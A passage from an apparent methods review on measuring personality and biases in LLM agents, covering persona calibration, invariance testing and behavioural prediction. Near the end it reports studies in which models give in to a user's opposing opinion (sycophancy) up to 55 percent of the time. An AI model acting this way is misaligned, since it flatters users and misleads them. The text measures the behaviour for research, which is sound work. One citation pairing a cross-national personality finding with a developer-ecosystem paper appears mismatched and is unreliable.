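| Anchoring (pull of an arbitrary first number) | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.43 | Strong | 56% | Weak |
| Overconfidence (outcomes inside 80% intervals) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.65 | Directional | 54% | Weak |
| Disposition effect (selling winners, keeping losers) | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.60 | Weak | 87% | Weak |
| Probability weighting (choosing long shots) | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Moderate | 14% | Strong |
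| Representativeness (trusting a good story) | 0.15 | 1.08 | 1.65 | Weak | 35% | Moderate |

None of the four parameters that Yee and Koh rate as strong is within 20 percent of the human value. They may have meant a different point in the range an agent can reach, since they also require that range to include the human value. The range for loss aversion, 1.12 to 3.00, includes the human λ of 2.25, so a milder prompt might produce that value, but someone would have to find and test that prompt. This explanation doesn't work for anchoring, where the rational profile is already above the human value and the biased profile is even higher.

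The loss-aversion figures in the table are those of GPT-4o-mini. With the loss-averse profile, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached a λ of 2.10 (an error of 7 percent), Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.60 (16 percent) and GPT-4o 2.85 (27 percent). Gemini already met the criterion with the rational profile, at 1.90, and the loss-averse profile only moved it from 0.35 below the human value to 0.35 above. Haiku reacted least to the prompts overall but came closest to people on loss aversion, herding and extrapolation, so a model that responds strongly to a profile is not necessarily easy to calibrate.

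Yee and Koh also wrote scenarios in which following the usual bias leads to a wrong answer. In one, an asset priced at $200 has just gone bankrupt and has a liquidation value of $5. An agent passes if it values the asset at $10 or less. The models passed 79 to 88 percent of the scenarios for loss aversion but only 8 to 18 percent for anchoring. Yee and Koh had required at least 70 percent for a moderate rating, so anchoring fails by this standard too, as do probability weighting and representativeness.

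Researchers can also check whether the parameters relate to each other as theory predicts. People who hate losses should be reluctant to sell shares at a loss, and people who trust their own judgment should follow the crowd less. Yee and Koh found a correlation of 0.42 between loss aversion in coin flips and the disposition effect, and −0.31 between overconfidence and herding. Loss aversion and herding were nearly unrelated (−0.08), so the prompts didn't just make the agents more biased in every way.

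But these correlations were calculated across all models and profiles together. If a loss-averse prompt raises two scores and a rational prompt lowers both, the scores will correlate even if they are unrelated among agents with the same prompt. The correlations show that the prompt affects different tasks consistently, which is useful for a developer. They are much weaker evidence that one underlying quantity drives both choices, as it does in people according to the theory.

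Yee and Koh put their extrapolation values into a simulated stock market. With the human value of 0.60, a month's return had an average correlation of 0.12 with the returns one to six months later. With the LLM value of 0.88, the average was 0.18, compared with 0.14 for real US shares. The simulated traders follow a formula that includes the extrapolation value, and no LLM makes their decisions. The simulation therefore tests how extrapolation affects prices, but not whether an LLM with that profile would trade this way.

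### Mixtures of simple agents

Even an agent with the average human λ can't stand in for a human sample, because people differ. One way to represent the differences is to create a few types of agent and fit the share of each type.

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, did this with dictator games, in which one player decides how to divide money with another. They used human choices from experiments that the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published in 2002. Without a persona, the LLMs chose quite differently from people. Horton and colleagues therefore prompted three types, an efficient agent that cares only about the total payoff, an inequity-averse agent that cares only about fairness, and a self-interested agent. They then looked for the shares w that minimize:

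‖w_E v_E + w_I v_I + w_S v_S − v_human‖²

Each v lists how often a type, or the human sample, chose the left-hand option in each of six games. The types' shares can't be negative and must add up to 1. For GPT-4o, the best-fitting mixture was 37 percent efficient, 10 percent inequity-averse and 53 percent self-interested.

In an invented game, the left option gives each player $400, while the right option gives the other player $700 and the chooser $380. The efficient agents choose right because its total is higher, and the other two types choose left. GPT-4o's mixture therefore predicts that 63 percent of people will choose left.

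Horton and colleagues then tested the mixtures on two-stage games, in which the first player can either settle the payoffs or leave the decision to the second. Across the four LLMs, the mean squared error fell from 0.182 without personas to 0.094 with the fitted mixtures. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 43 and 31 percentage points. The mixtures therefore improved predictions for games that weren't used in the fitting, but the predictions were still far from precise. A pool of agents that split evenly between left and right in every game would be another useful baseline, since it could have a similar error if the human choices varied widely.

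Both sets of games come from the same 2002 paper, which Horton and colleagues say is almost certainly in the models' training data. Memorization can't fully explain the results, because the agents without personas had the same training and did worse. But the transfer is only to related games from the same experimenters.

The fitted shares depend on which LLM plays the types, so they don't estimate how many people are selfish. For the other three LLMs, the best mixture contained no inequity-averse agents, although the human data were the same. Each model plays the types slightly differently, and the shares compensate for that. The fit also doesn't show whether individuals are consistent. If 52 percent of people choose left in a game, about half of the population may always choose left, or each person may choose left about half the time. The mixture assumes fixed types, and only data that follow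 the same people from game to game can test this assumption.

### The right mean and the wrong spread

A simulated sample can match the human average and still contain almost no personas that resemble people with very high or very low scores. In the first invented norm sample, extraversion has a mean of 3.4 and an SD of 0.6. If a developer creates 1,000 personas with the same mean but an SD of only 0.2, and both sets of scores are normally distributed, almost none of the personas will be as extraverted or as introverted as the people at the ends of the human range.

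| | 1,000 people | 1,000 simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| SD | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Score above 4.0 | 159 | 1 |
| Score from 3.1 to 3.7 (average by the IPIP rule) | 383 | 866 |
| Score below 2.8 | 159 | 1 |

The two means are identical, so comparing them would show no difference. To compare the whole distributions, the developer can sort both sets of scores, pair them in order from lowest to highest, and average the absolute gaps between pairs. This average, called the Wasserstein distance, is about 0.32 points here.

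The same failure can go unnoticed in a digital twin, an agent meant to answer as a particular person would. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and three small open models the Facebook posts of 125 people. They had the models answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as each person, then compared the results with that person's real scores.

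On openness, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points when it answered one item at a time. Drawing a random score from a human norm distribution gave an error of 0.68, so GPT-4 seems to have learned something from the posts. But two of the small models had an error of 0.47 without seeing any posts. GPT-4's error also varied widely with people's openness, from about 0.2 for the highest quarter to 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the lowest quarter. The median openness score in this sample was 4.25, so a model that describes nearly everyone as open will be right most of the time.

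Average error can be lower for predictions that lack spread. In a bell-shaped population with an SD of 0.6, guessing the mean for everybody gives an average error of 0.48 points, even though all 125 people get the same score. Random guesses with the correct spread give 0.68. Di Cursi and colleagues therefore report errors separately for low, middle and high scorers, and most of the models' apparent successes shrink or disappear at one end of the scale.

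GPT-4 did better when the researchers gave it the person's actual Big Five scores instead of posts. With those scores, it beat the random baseline on extraversion and neuroticism for low, middle and high scorers. Inferring a profile from someone's writing and acting it out are separate tasks, so a developer has to check both. All four models are now old, and Di Cursi and colleagues expect that newer ones may do better.

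Developers can also optimize the spread of answers directly. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to repeatedly revise a program that writes personas, and kept the versions whose personas gave more varied answers. It compared 100 of the resulting personas with 1,000 people who had taken the Big Five Inventory. The personas covered 62.9 percent of the human distribution, compared with 51.5 percent for personas based on US demographic statistics, so realistic ages and occupations evidently don't guarantee a realistic range of personalities. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between distributions and is zero for a perfect match, was 0.99 for the new personas and 3.00 for the demographic ones.

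Paglieri and colleagues aimed for wide coverage, which doesn't match people because human scores cluster in the middle. They point out that a developer can resample a varied population afterwards to match human scores. If 20 percent of personas score above 4.0 but only 16 percent of people do, each of these personas gets a weight of 0.8. Weighting can't fix the narrow sample in the table, where a single persona would have to represent 159 people.

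### Separate data for fitting and checking

Overfitting means adjusting an agent to the chance features of one data set, so that it matches those data better than it will match new ones. The risk grows with the number of settings a developer can change. Bach's model has 16 such numbers, four for each of the four needs he uses for the Big Five, so using it to match one person's five trait scores would prove very little. Horton and colleagues fitted three shares to six games, but only two were free to vary, since the third follows from the other two. A written prompt has no countable settings, and a developer can keep rewording it until the scores fit.

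A fitted model should be checked on people whose data were not used to fit it. In *PsyWorld*, Qin, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict people's next action from their questionnaire scores and current situation as they collected coins in a virtual building. They trained it on 240 participants, used 25 for validation, and tested it on another 48. It predicted 90.4 percent of the next actions correctly, compared with 73.9 percent for always naming the most common action and 75.4 percent for a model that directly imitated the participants.

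The split shows that the predictions work for new people, but not that the questionnaire is the reason, because the main comparisons don't include a version without the questionnaire scores. The model's predicted actions had almost the same overall frequencies as the real ones, yet it correctly predicted only 13 to 26 percent of the occasions when participants used teleportation. Even a nearly perfect match in overall frequencies can hide poor predictions of rare actions. Qin and colleagues say that their results don't establish psychological causes.

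**Tests.** A profile fitted on one questionnaire needs checking on another. Paglieri and colleagues used an LLM to write 50 questionnaires, 30 for training, 10 for validation and 10 for the final test. They also kept the human answers to the Big Five Inventory out of the optimization. However, the inventory was one of four examples they showed the LLM, so it was not entirely new material.

The check should include situations and technical settings that the developer didn't use for fitting. Horton and colleagues changed the structure of the game. Yee and Koh varied the temperature, and their estimates were fairly stable up to 0.7 but much noisier at 1.0, where the standard deviation exceeded 30 percent of the mean. An agent calibrated at 0.5 may therefore miss its target when run at 1.0.

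The developer also needs to know when to stop adjusting the agents. Two random samples of 100 people from a population with an SD of 0.6 will typically differ in their means by almost 0.1 points. An agent population that matches one such sample to within 0.01 has partly copied its sampling error, and further adjustment will not bring it closer to people in general. If the human sample is large enough, the developer can split it in half and compare the halves to see how close a match is worth pursuing.

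## Checking whether the scores have the same structure as in people

An agent can match human scores on several tests and still arrive at those scores in a different way. Suppose people's scores on an extraversion scale follow this rule:

score = 3.4 + 0.6 × trait level

The trait level is in human standard deviations from the average, so an average person has a trait level of 0 and scores 3.4, as in the first invented norm sample. If a group of agents instead follows the rule 4.0 + 0.6 × trait level, perhaps because they agree with items more readily, an agent with an average trait level scores 4.0, which the norm table converts to a T-score of 60. That T-score is right for a person who scores 4.0, but it overstates the agent's trait level by one standard deviation.

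Measurement invariance rules this out. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, give a simplified definition that amounts to:

P(answers | trait level, group) = P(answers | trait level)

A person and an agent with the same trait level should have the same expected answers on the test, a property called measurement invariance. Researchers can't observe trait levels directly, so they test invariance using the correlations among the items.

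### Factors and loadings

Factor analysis starts from a table of correlations between items. If respondents who start conversations also tend to like parties and talk a lot, one factor may account for the correlations among those three items. An item's loading shows how strongly answers to it are related to a factor. With standardized scores, two items that load 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor and on nothing else should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Neither should correlate with an item that loads only on an unrelated factor.

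In an exploratory analysis, the software finds the loadings that best reproduce the table, and the researcher checks whether the extraversion items load on the same factor. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides in advance which items may load on which factor and measures how well that model fits. Sühr and colleagues use the common limits of at least 0.95 for the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is perfect, and at most 0.06 for the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), where 0 is perfect.

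Personality questionnaires often miss these limits even with people, but the broad pattern is fairly stable. According to *A large-scale, in-depth analysis of developers' personalities in the Apache ecosystem* (2019), Schmitt and colleagues found the five factors in a study of 56 nations and in each of ten world regions.

### Three steps of invariance

To compare people with agents, researchers fit the same confirmatory model to both groups. They then constrain more and more of its parameters to be equal across the groups and check whether the fit gets clearly worse.

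| Step | What has to be equal in both groups | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factor | Whether the items sort into the same traits |
| Metric | Also the size of the loadings | Differences and correlations within each group, such as the effect of a prompt in trait units |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts (the expected answers at a trait level of zero) | Group averages, and an agent's score with human norms |

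Agents that follow the rule 4.0 + 0.6 × trait level would pass the metric step and fail the scalar step. If their rule were 3.4 + 0.2 × trait level, they would fail the metric step too, and a prompt that raised the trait by a full standard deviation would appear to raise it by a third of a standard deviation.

The scalar test can miss a general tendency to agree. If agents rate their agreement with every item one point higher than people do, and all items are forward-keyed with equal loadings, their answers look exactly like those of a more extraverted group. Including reverse-keyed items would make the difference detectable.

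### The multitrait-multimethod table

A simpler check needs only scale scores. The researcher measures at least two traits with at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table. Here is an invented example for a few hundred personas, each with questionnaire scores and ratings from observers who read its conversations.

| | Extraversion, questionnaire | Agreeableness, questionnaire | Extraversion, observers | Agreeableness, observers |
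|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, questionnaire | – | | | |
| Agreeableness, questionnaire | 0.60 | – | | |
| Extraversion, observers | 0.50 | 0.15 | – | |
| Agreeableness, observers | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 | – |

Scores for the same trait measured by different methods correlate at 0.50 and 0.45, which is convergent evidence. These correlations are well above the 0.15 and 0.20 between different traits measured by different methods, as they should be for a valid test. But different traits measured by the same method correlate even more strongly, at 0.60 and 0.55, so something about the method raises both scores at once. This would happen on the questionnaire if personas agreed with everything, and in the ratings if observers rated a likeable persona highly on every trait.

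### Many personas of one model

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) presents the most thorough positive case. The preprint covers 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

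If a model answers the same way every time, its scores can't be correlated, so the researchers varied the prompts. They combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options, which produced 1,250 simulated respondents per model. The biographies contain everyday statements such as "I like to remodel homes" but no trait scores. Each respondent took the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the 44-item BFI and 11 tests of related attributes. The researchers gave the model one item at a time and recorded the answer option to which it assigned the highest probability.

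The researchers used the same 1,250 prompts for every test, so they could pair the scores. For each model, they calculated how strongly each IPIP-NEO trait correlated with the same trait on the BFI, then subtracted its correlations with the other traits (ignoring minus signs). They required an average gap of at least 0.40. The invented table above would fail because its gap is 0.475 − 0.175 = 0.30.

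| Model | Training | Same trait on both tests (average correlation) | Gap to different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Instruction-tuned | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.28 | 0.09 |
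| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.48 |

All the base models, which have only learned to continue text, failed. A persona of Llama 2 70B that scored high for extraversion on one test was no more likely than any other persona to score high on the second. Among instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow instructions, larger ones generally did better. Five of the 18 models reached a gap of 0.40.

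Reliability followed the same pattern. Cronbach's alpha for the base PaLM 62B model ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 depending on the trait, while the reliability figures for its instruction-tuned version averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. The larger tuned models also reproduced many of the links psychologists find between traits and other attributes. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement, 0.73 with valuing conformity and 0.59 with valuing security.

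These results are good evidence that personas of a large tuned model answer coherently across questionnaires. The evidence is weaker than the number of respondents suggests, because 25 of them share each biography. If half the variance in scores lay between biographies, correcting for clustered data would reduce the 1,250 respondents to the equivalent of about 96 independent ones. Both "methods" are also questionnaires, so they share any answering habits the prompt produces. Serapio-García and colleagues recognized this risk and also compared the test scores with social media posts that the models wrote when prompted to play personas with specified traits.

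If a model passes this check, a developer can use its IPIP-NEO scores to rank its personas and can compare the correlations between traits with those in people. T-scores based on human norms require further checks because they depend on the intercepts, which don't affect correlations between scale scores.

### Nine levels of each trait

In a second experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues tried to set the models' traits. They started from 70 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", that Lewis Goldberg had linked to the Big Five using human ratings. After filling gaps, they had a list of 104 trait adjectives. They added qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to describe nine levels of each trait. They combined each level of the five traits with 50 biographies, which gave 2,250 respondents per model.

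In 11 of the 12 models tested, the prompted level and the IPIP-NEO score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. The size of the change in scores varied much more across models. Between the lowest and highest prompted levels, Flan-PaLM 540B's median score moved by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4, while Mistral 7B Instruct's moved by only 0.78. Traits that the prompt didn't mention stayed fairly stable in the 62-billion-parameter model that the researchers plot in detail, although conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted somewhat.

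The task became harder when the prompt set all five traits to extremes at once. Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness rose from 2.37 to 4.12 when agreeableness was the only target, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when all five traits were targeted. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o still moved each trait by at least 2.5 points on average.

The shaping experiment shows that a developer can raise or lower a trait through prompts and get scores in roughly the intended order. It can't show that a model organizes personality into five traits by itself, because the prompts already group the adjectives by human trait. If a researcher varies the five traits independently in the prompts and the model understands the adjectives, a factor analysis of its answers will tend to find five factors.

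### The same kind of persona without the five factors

Sühr and colleagues used persona descriptions from Serapio-García and colleagues but analyzed individual items instead of scale totals. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B answered the 60-item BFI-2 as 100 personas, with earlier answers either visible or hidden. In human samples, a component analysis (a close relative of exploratory factor analysis) sorts the 60 items into five clear groups. None of the models' answers formed these groups in any condition, though GPT-4's partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items.

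The researchers then ran confirmatory analyses. The table shows the results when earlier answers were visible, averaged over the five traits except in the last column.

| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
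| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Llama 2 has the highest alpha and the worst fit for the five traits together. Alpha is evidence of reliability only if one factor underlies the scale. All three models also tended to agree with opposite statements, which can create false consistency.

The human row is a reason for caution, because people's scores also miss the 0.95 limit everywhere. With one factor per trait, GPT-4's scores fit about as well as people's. When the statistical model divides each trait into facets, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion, the human fit improves to 0.90 and GPT-4's falls to 0.55. Adding a factor for the tendency to agree brings the human fit to or near the usual limits, but the software couldn't find a solution for the LLMs. The human figure for all five traits comes from a different questionnaire. Some of the misfit may be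 sampling noise, since 100 respondents are few for a 60-item model.

The invariance steps require an acceptable fit within each group, so Sühr and colleagues couldn't begin them. Their results provide no basis for converting these models' BFI-2 scores into human T-scores.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Serapio-García and colleagues' data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, scores for the same trait on two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.84. This was only 0.28 higher than the average correlation between different traits, which was about 0.56. Different traits correlated at around 0.4 even for GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, although Serapio-García and colleagues describe the human traits as only weakly correlated. Two questionnaires can rank personas in much the same order even when the traits overlap, and item-level analysis will detect that overlap. Sühr and colleagues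 also acknowledge that the PaLM models may simulate human variety better than the models they tested, or that the 300-item IPIP-NEO may work better than the BFI-2.

### Many runs without a persona

In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two questionnaires to 365 people in the United Kingdom. They also gave both questionnaires about 400 times each to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, using no personas and a random temperature between 0 and 1 for each run. One is the HEXACO-60, which measures six traits, including honesty-humility. The other is the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which covers traits such as psychopathy and sadistic cruelty.

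GPT-4 Turbo gave some items the same answer in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. On the dark-trait scale, the other two models' answers shared too little variance to contain factors. On the HEXACO-60, the confirmatory model fitted the human answers only moderately (CFI 0.75). For GPT-3.5 Turbo it produced impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 it produced no solution. An exploratory analysis of the human answers mostly recovered the expected traits. In both GPT models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, which suggests that the factor reflects the direction of the wording rather than a trait.

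Scale scores alone would have given a different impression. People high in honesty-humility should score low on dark traits, and Peereboom and colleagues compared these correlations:

| Correlation of honesty-humility with | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful psychopathy | −0.57 | 0.41 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| Grandiose entitlement | −0.50 | 0.41 | −0.22 | −0.13 |
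| Sadistic cruelty | −0.33 | 0.40 | −0.22 | No variation |
| Entitlement rage | −0.37 | 0.41 | −0.23 | −0.11 |

GPT-4's correlations are all negative, as theory predicts. A researcher who checked only these correlations might have called the test valid for GPT-4, even though the items form no sensible factors in its answers.

Repeated runs of one model are an odd sample for studying personality structure, since they resemble one person retaking a test. Peereboom and colleagues assume that a model is like a population but acknowledge that this may be wrong. They add that even if a model is more like an individual, the correlations with dark traits should have the expected sign. That doesn't follow, because traits that vary together across people need not vary together when one person retakes a test. Their results do show that researchers can't compare correlations across repeated runs with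 correlations across people.

Another way to create variety is to fix the first answer at random and let the model continue from there. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, did this with a questionnaire about online product recommendations and report that four older models generally met their criteria for validity. Sühr and colleagues did much the same with the BFI-2 and found no five-factor structure. This may be because all 13 statements in the shopping questionnaire are favorable, so a model that keeps giving answers similar to its first will look consistent, whereas the BFI-2 has reverse-keyed items for every trait.

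### Many models

Someone choosing between assistants wants to know how models differ from each other. In *Personality Without Persons*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) compared 244 models from 49 families, far more than earlier studies had. They first judged whether the items of five Big Five inventories suit LLMs. The original human items were inadequate, but items adapted for LLMs could be adequate. The researchers then gave all the models the inventory that did best.

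Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the total variance in scores, so knowing which model produced a score barely helps predict it. Four of the five traits merged, with correlations of at least 0.92, so any two of them share about 85 percent or more of their variance. Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions suggested that tuning moves scores towards socially desirable traits.

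Under these conditions, a table that ranks models on five traits contains little more than two separate pieces of information, and not much of either. Comparing the scores with human norms can't fix this, because the configural step already fails.

Models may still differ in consistent ways that the Big Five doesn't describe. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a five-factor solution for new items about observable tendencies. But a factor found among models can have a cause with no human counterpart. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) shows that the dominant factor in models' scores on ability benchmarks mostly reflects parameter count.

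### What the persona brings with it

The favorable and unfavorable results mostly concern different kinds of variation. Serapio-García and colleagues varied the character and held the model fixed, while Zierahn and colleagues compared models. Evidence that GPT-4o can play a consistent extravert and a consistent introvert doesn't show whether GPT-4o is more extraverted than Llama. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes simulating human psychology from assessing a model's own properties.

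The human-like structure may even come from the persona. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), persona prompts brought the average alphas for the five BFI-44 traits to between 0.79 and 0.86, about the human level. When the researchers varied generic settings instead, GPT-4o mini gave nearly identical answers every time and its alphas were close to zero.

A biography that never mentions personality can have this effect because models have learned which traits people expect to occur together. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, used millions of ratings of fictional characters to calculate how people relate 385 traits to one another. They then located the same traits in the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B, where the relations between traits correlated at 0.77 with those from the human ratings. A model given a persona who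 does yoga and works in an animal shelter can fill in the rest of the character much as a reader would.

However, traits correlate more strongly in impressions of characters than in real people. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) compared how trait words relate to each other in 18 older language models and in human survey ratings. The correlations mostly had the same direction but were much stronger in the models, and none of the models recovered neuroticism or intellect as a separate component. If this exaggeration carries over to today's personas, their traits will overlap more than people's do, as in the studies by Serapio-García and Sühr.

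### Testing invariance for a particular agent

A developer who wants a defensible T-score for the invented agent can run the invariance steps on the model behind it. The developer needs answers from several hundred personas on the same model version, with biographies that don't name the traits, and human answers to each item, such as those in Johnson's archive. If the five factors appear in the personas' answers but a few items have different intercepts than in people, the developer can drop those items and recompute the human norms from the rest. If the factors don't appear, the developer should report raw scores without a human percentile.

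Passing all three steps would justify using human norms for personas of that model. An assistant without a persona is a single respondent, so factor analysis cannot establish invariance for it.

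## Checking whether the scores predict behaviour

A questionnaire can have the right factors and still be useless for predicting what an agent does. The answers alone can't show whether the scores predict behavior, so a researcher needs a behavioral criterion, which is something the agent does that the trait should influence.

### Choosing the behavior and the direction

For the invented outgoing agent, the developer could count how often it messages other agents when its task doesn't require it to. Asking the agent whether it would send such messages can't replace the count, because the answer is another self-report. The count also has to vary between agents, because no score can correlate with it if every agent messages others at every opportunity.

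Some behavior varies mostly at random, which limits the correlation that a researcher can expect to see:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the behavior)

If the scores have a reliability of 0.84 and the behavior has a reliability of 0.31, the correlation between them can't exceed 0.51, however strongly the trait influences the behavior. A weak correlation is hard to interpret until someone has measured the behavior twice to estimate its reliability.

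Researchers also need to write down whether they expect a positive or negative correlation before they collect data, because they could explain either one after seeing it. For example, an agreeable agent might give in to a user's opinion to avoid conflict, or resist because it cares about giving good advice.

### How well scores predict behavior in people

The human benchmark for predicting behavior from broad traits is low. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* cites Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* for the finding that these traits rarely correlate above about 0.20 with specific behavior. People's stated intentions are a better predictor, correlating at about 0.47 with the intended behavior in a 2001 meta-analysis by Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner.

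With a correlation of 0.20 and normally distributed scores, the person who scores higher in a random pair also shows more of the behavior about 56 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.47, this rises to 66 percent. An agent's extraversion score may therefore predict a single act as well as a person's score does, even if it predicts only slightly better than a coin flip.

Weak correlations take many respondents to detect. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 percent level, the required number is approximately:

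n = (2.8 / artanh r)² + 3

Here r is the true correlation and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. Detecting a correlation of 0.20 takes about 194 respondents, and detecting one of 0.40 takes about 47. With 25 models, a researcher can reliably detect only correlations above about 0.53, and with 11 models only those above about 0.76. A study of 25 models would miss a true correlation of 0.20 about five times out of six.

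It is often cheaper to observe each respondent more often than to find more respondents. If a trait correlates at r with behavior in one situation, its correlation with average behavior over k situations is:

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between behavior in one situation and behavior in another. With r = 0.20 and an invented ρ of 0.15, averaging over ten situations raises the correlation to 0.41, and the researcher needs about 44 respondents instead of 194.

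### Broad traits and four tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave the Big Five Inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire to 12 instruction-tuned models, from the small Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then tested the models on text versions of four psychological tasks, which provide five measures of behavior.

| Task | What the model does | Measure |
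|---|---|---|
| Card game | Decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, risking a penalty | Number of cards |
| Implicit bias | Pairs words for two social groups with attributes such as "good" and "bad" | Bias score from −1 to 1 |
| Honesty | Answers factual questions and rates its confidence, then rates it again on review | Confidence against accuracy; first rating against second |
| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion | Share of answers changed |

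The researchers took the expected direction of each relationship from human studies. For instance, extraversion should go with more risk-taking, and self-regulation with less stereotyping. Each model completed everything 27 times, under three system prompts, three temperatures and three random seeds.

About 24 percent of the links between a trait and a measure were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the same direction as in people, where guessing would give 50 percent. Across all links, significant or not, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human direction on 64 percent, GPT-4o on 68 percent and Qwen3 235B on 82 percent, while the small and medium-sized models were near 50 percent. Only Qwen3 235B did significantly better than chance, and with 12 models there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one would reach significance by luck.

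Small samples don't fully explain the poor result. If correlations of 0.20 held within each model and the 27 runs were independent, about 84 percent of the links should have been in the right direction. But the comparison with people is also uneven, because the runs of one model differ only in their settings, as in Peereboom and colleagues' study, while the human figure describes differences between people. The result shows that changes in a model's self-description don't track changes in its behavior, but it is weaker evidence about whether an agreeable model gives in more than a disagreeable one.

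In a second experiment, closer to what developers do, Han and colleagues prompted the models with an agreeable persona, written in three different ways. Agreeableness scores rose strongly each time, while the effect on sycophancy ranged from none to small but significant, depending on the wording. A persona with strong self-regulation raised self-regulation scores, and conscientiousness scores even more, but had no detectable effect on risk-taking.

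### Intentions about one specific act

Broad traits predict single acts poorly even in people, so the fault might lie with the questionnaire rather than the models. Largely the same team tested this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, using questionnaires based on the theory of planned behavior, which deals with particular acts. These questionnaires ask about a person's attitude to the act, whether others expect it, how much control the person has over it, and whether the person intends to do it. One item reads, "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

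The researchers gave the same four tasks to 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. Each questionnaire had two versions that covered opposite policies, such as trusting one's own judgment or deferring when uncertain. The behavior score measured how well the model's conduct matched the policy covered in its version. Models did the task either after the questionnaire in the same conversation or in a new conversation, where they couldn't see their earlier answers.

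| Task and questionnaire scale | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | Agreement of self-reports across conditions | Agreement of behavior across conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (attitude) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy (intention) | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game (intention) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias (intention) | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

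In the same conversation, the average correlation over all scales and tasks was 0.25, or 0.40 without the implicit-bias task, which is within the human range for intentions. The Big Five did far worse, with even the best trait for each of the other three tasks correlating with behavior at only 0.06 or 0.07. The confidence intervals reach about 0.2, so these results barely rule out the human benchmark for broad traits.

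The Big Five scores also showed little stable variation that could predict behaviour. When a model took the inventory twice under the same settings, its two scores on a trait correlated at only 0.01 to 0.10. Adding personas raised this figure to 0.61 for openness, and openness then correlated at 0.21 with risk-taking in the same conversation, about as strongly as expected in people. The researchers made several comparisons and call this increase only suggestive, but it fits the explanation that a trait score can't predict much unless respondents really differ in the trait.

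### When the questionnaire changes the behavior

The sycophancy result shows why the order of testing matters. The models never gave in to the user's opinion after answering questions about independent judgment, but they gave in 43 percent of the time after questions about deferring when uncertain. In a new conversation without a questionnaire, they gave in 55 percent of the time. The questionnaire's text influenced what the models did next, an effect called priming. Testing for sycophancy after asking about it in the same conversation may therefore reveal far less of it than users will see.

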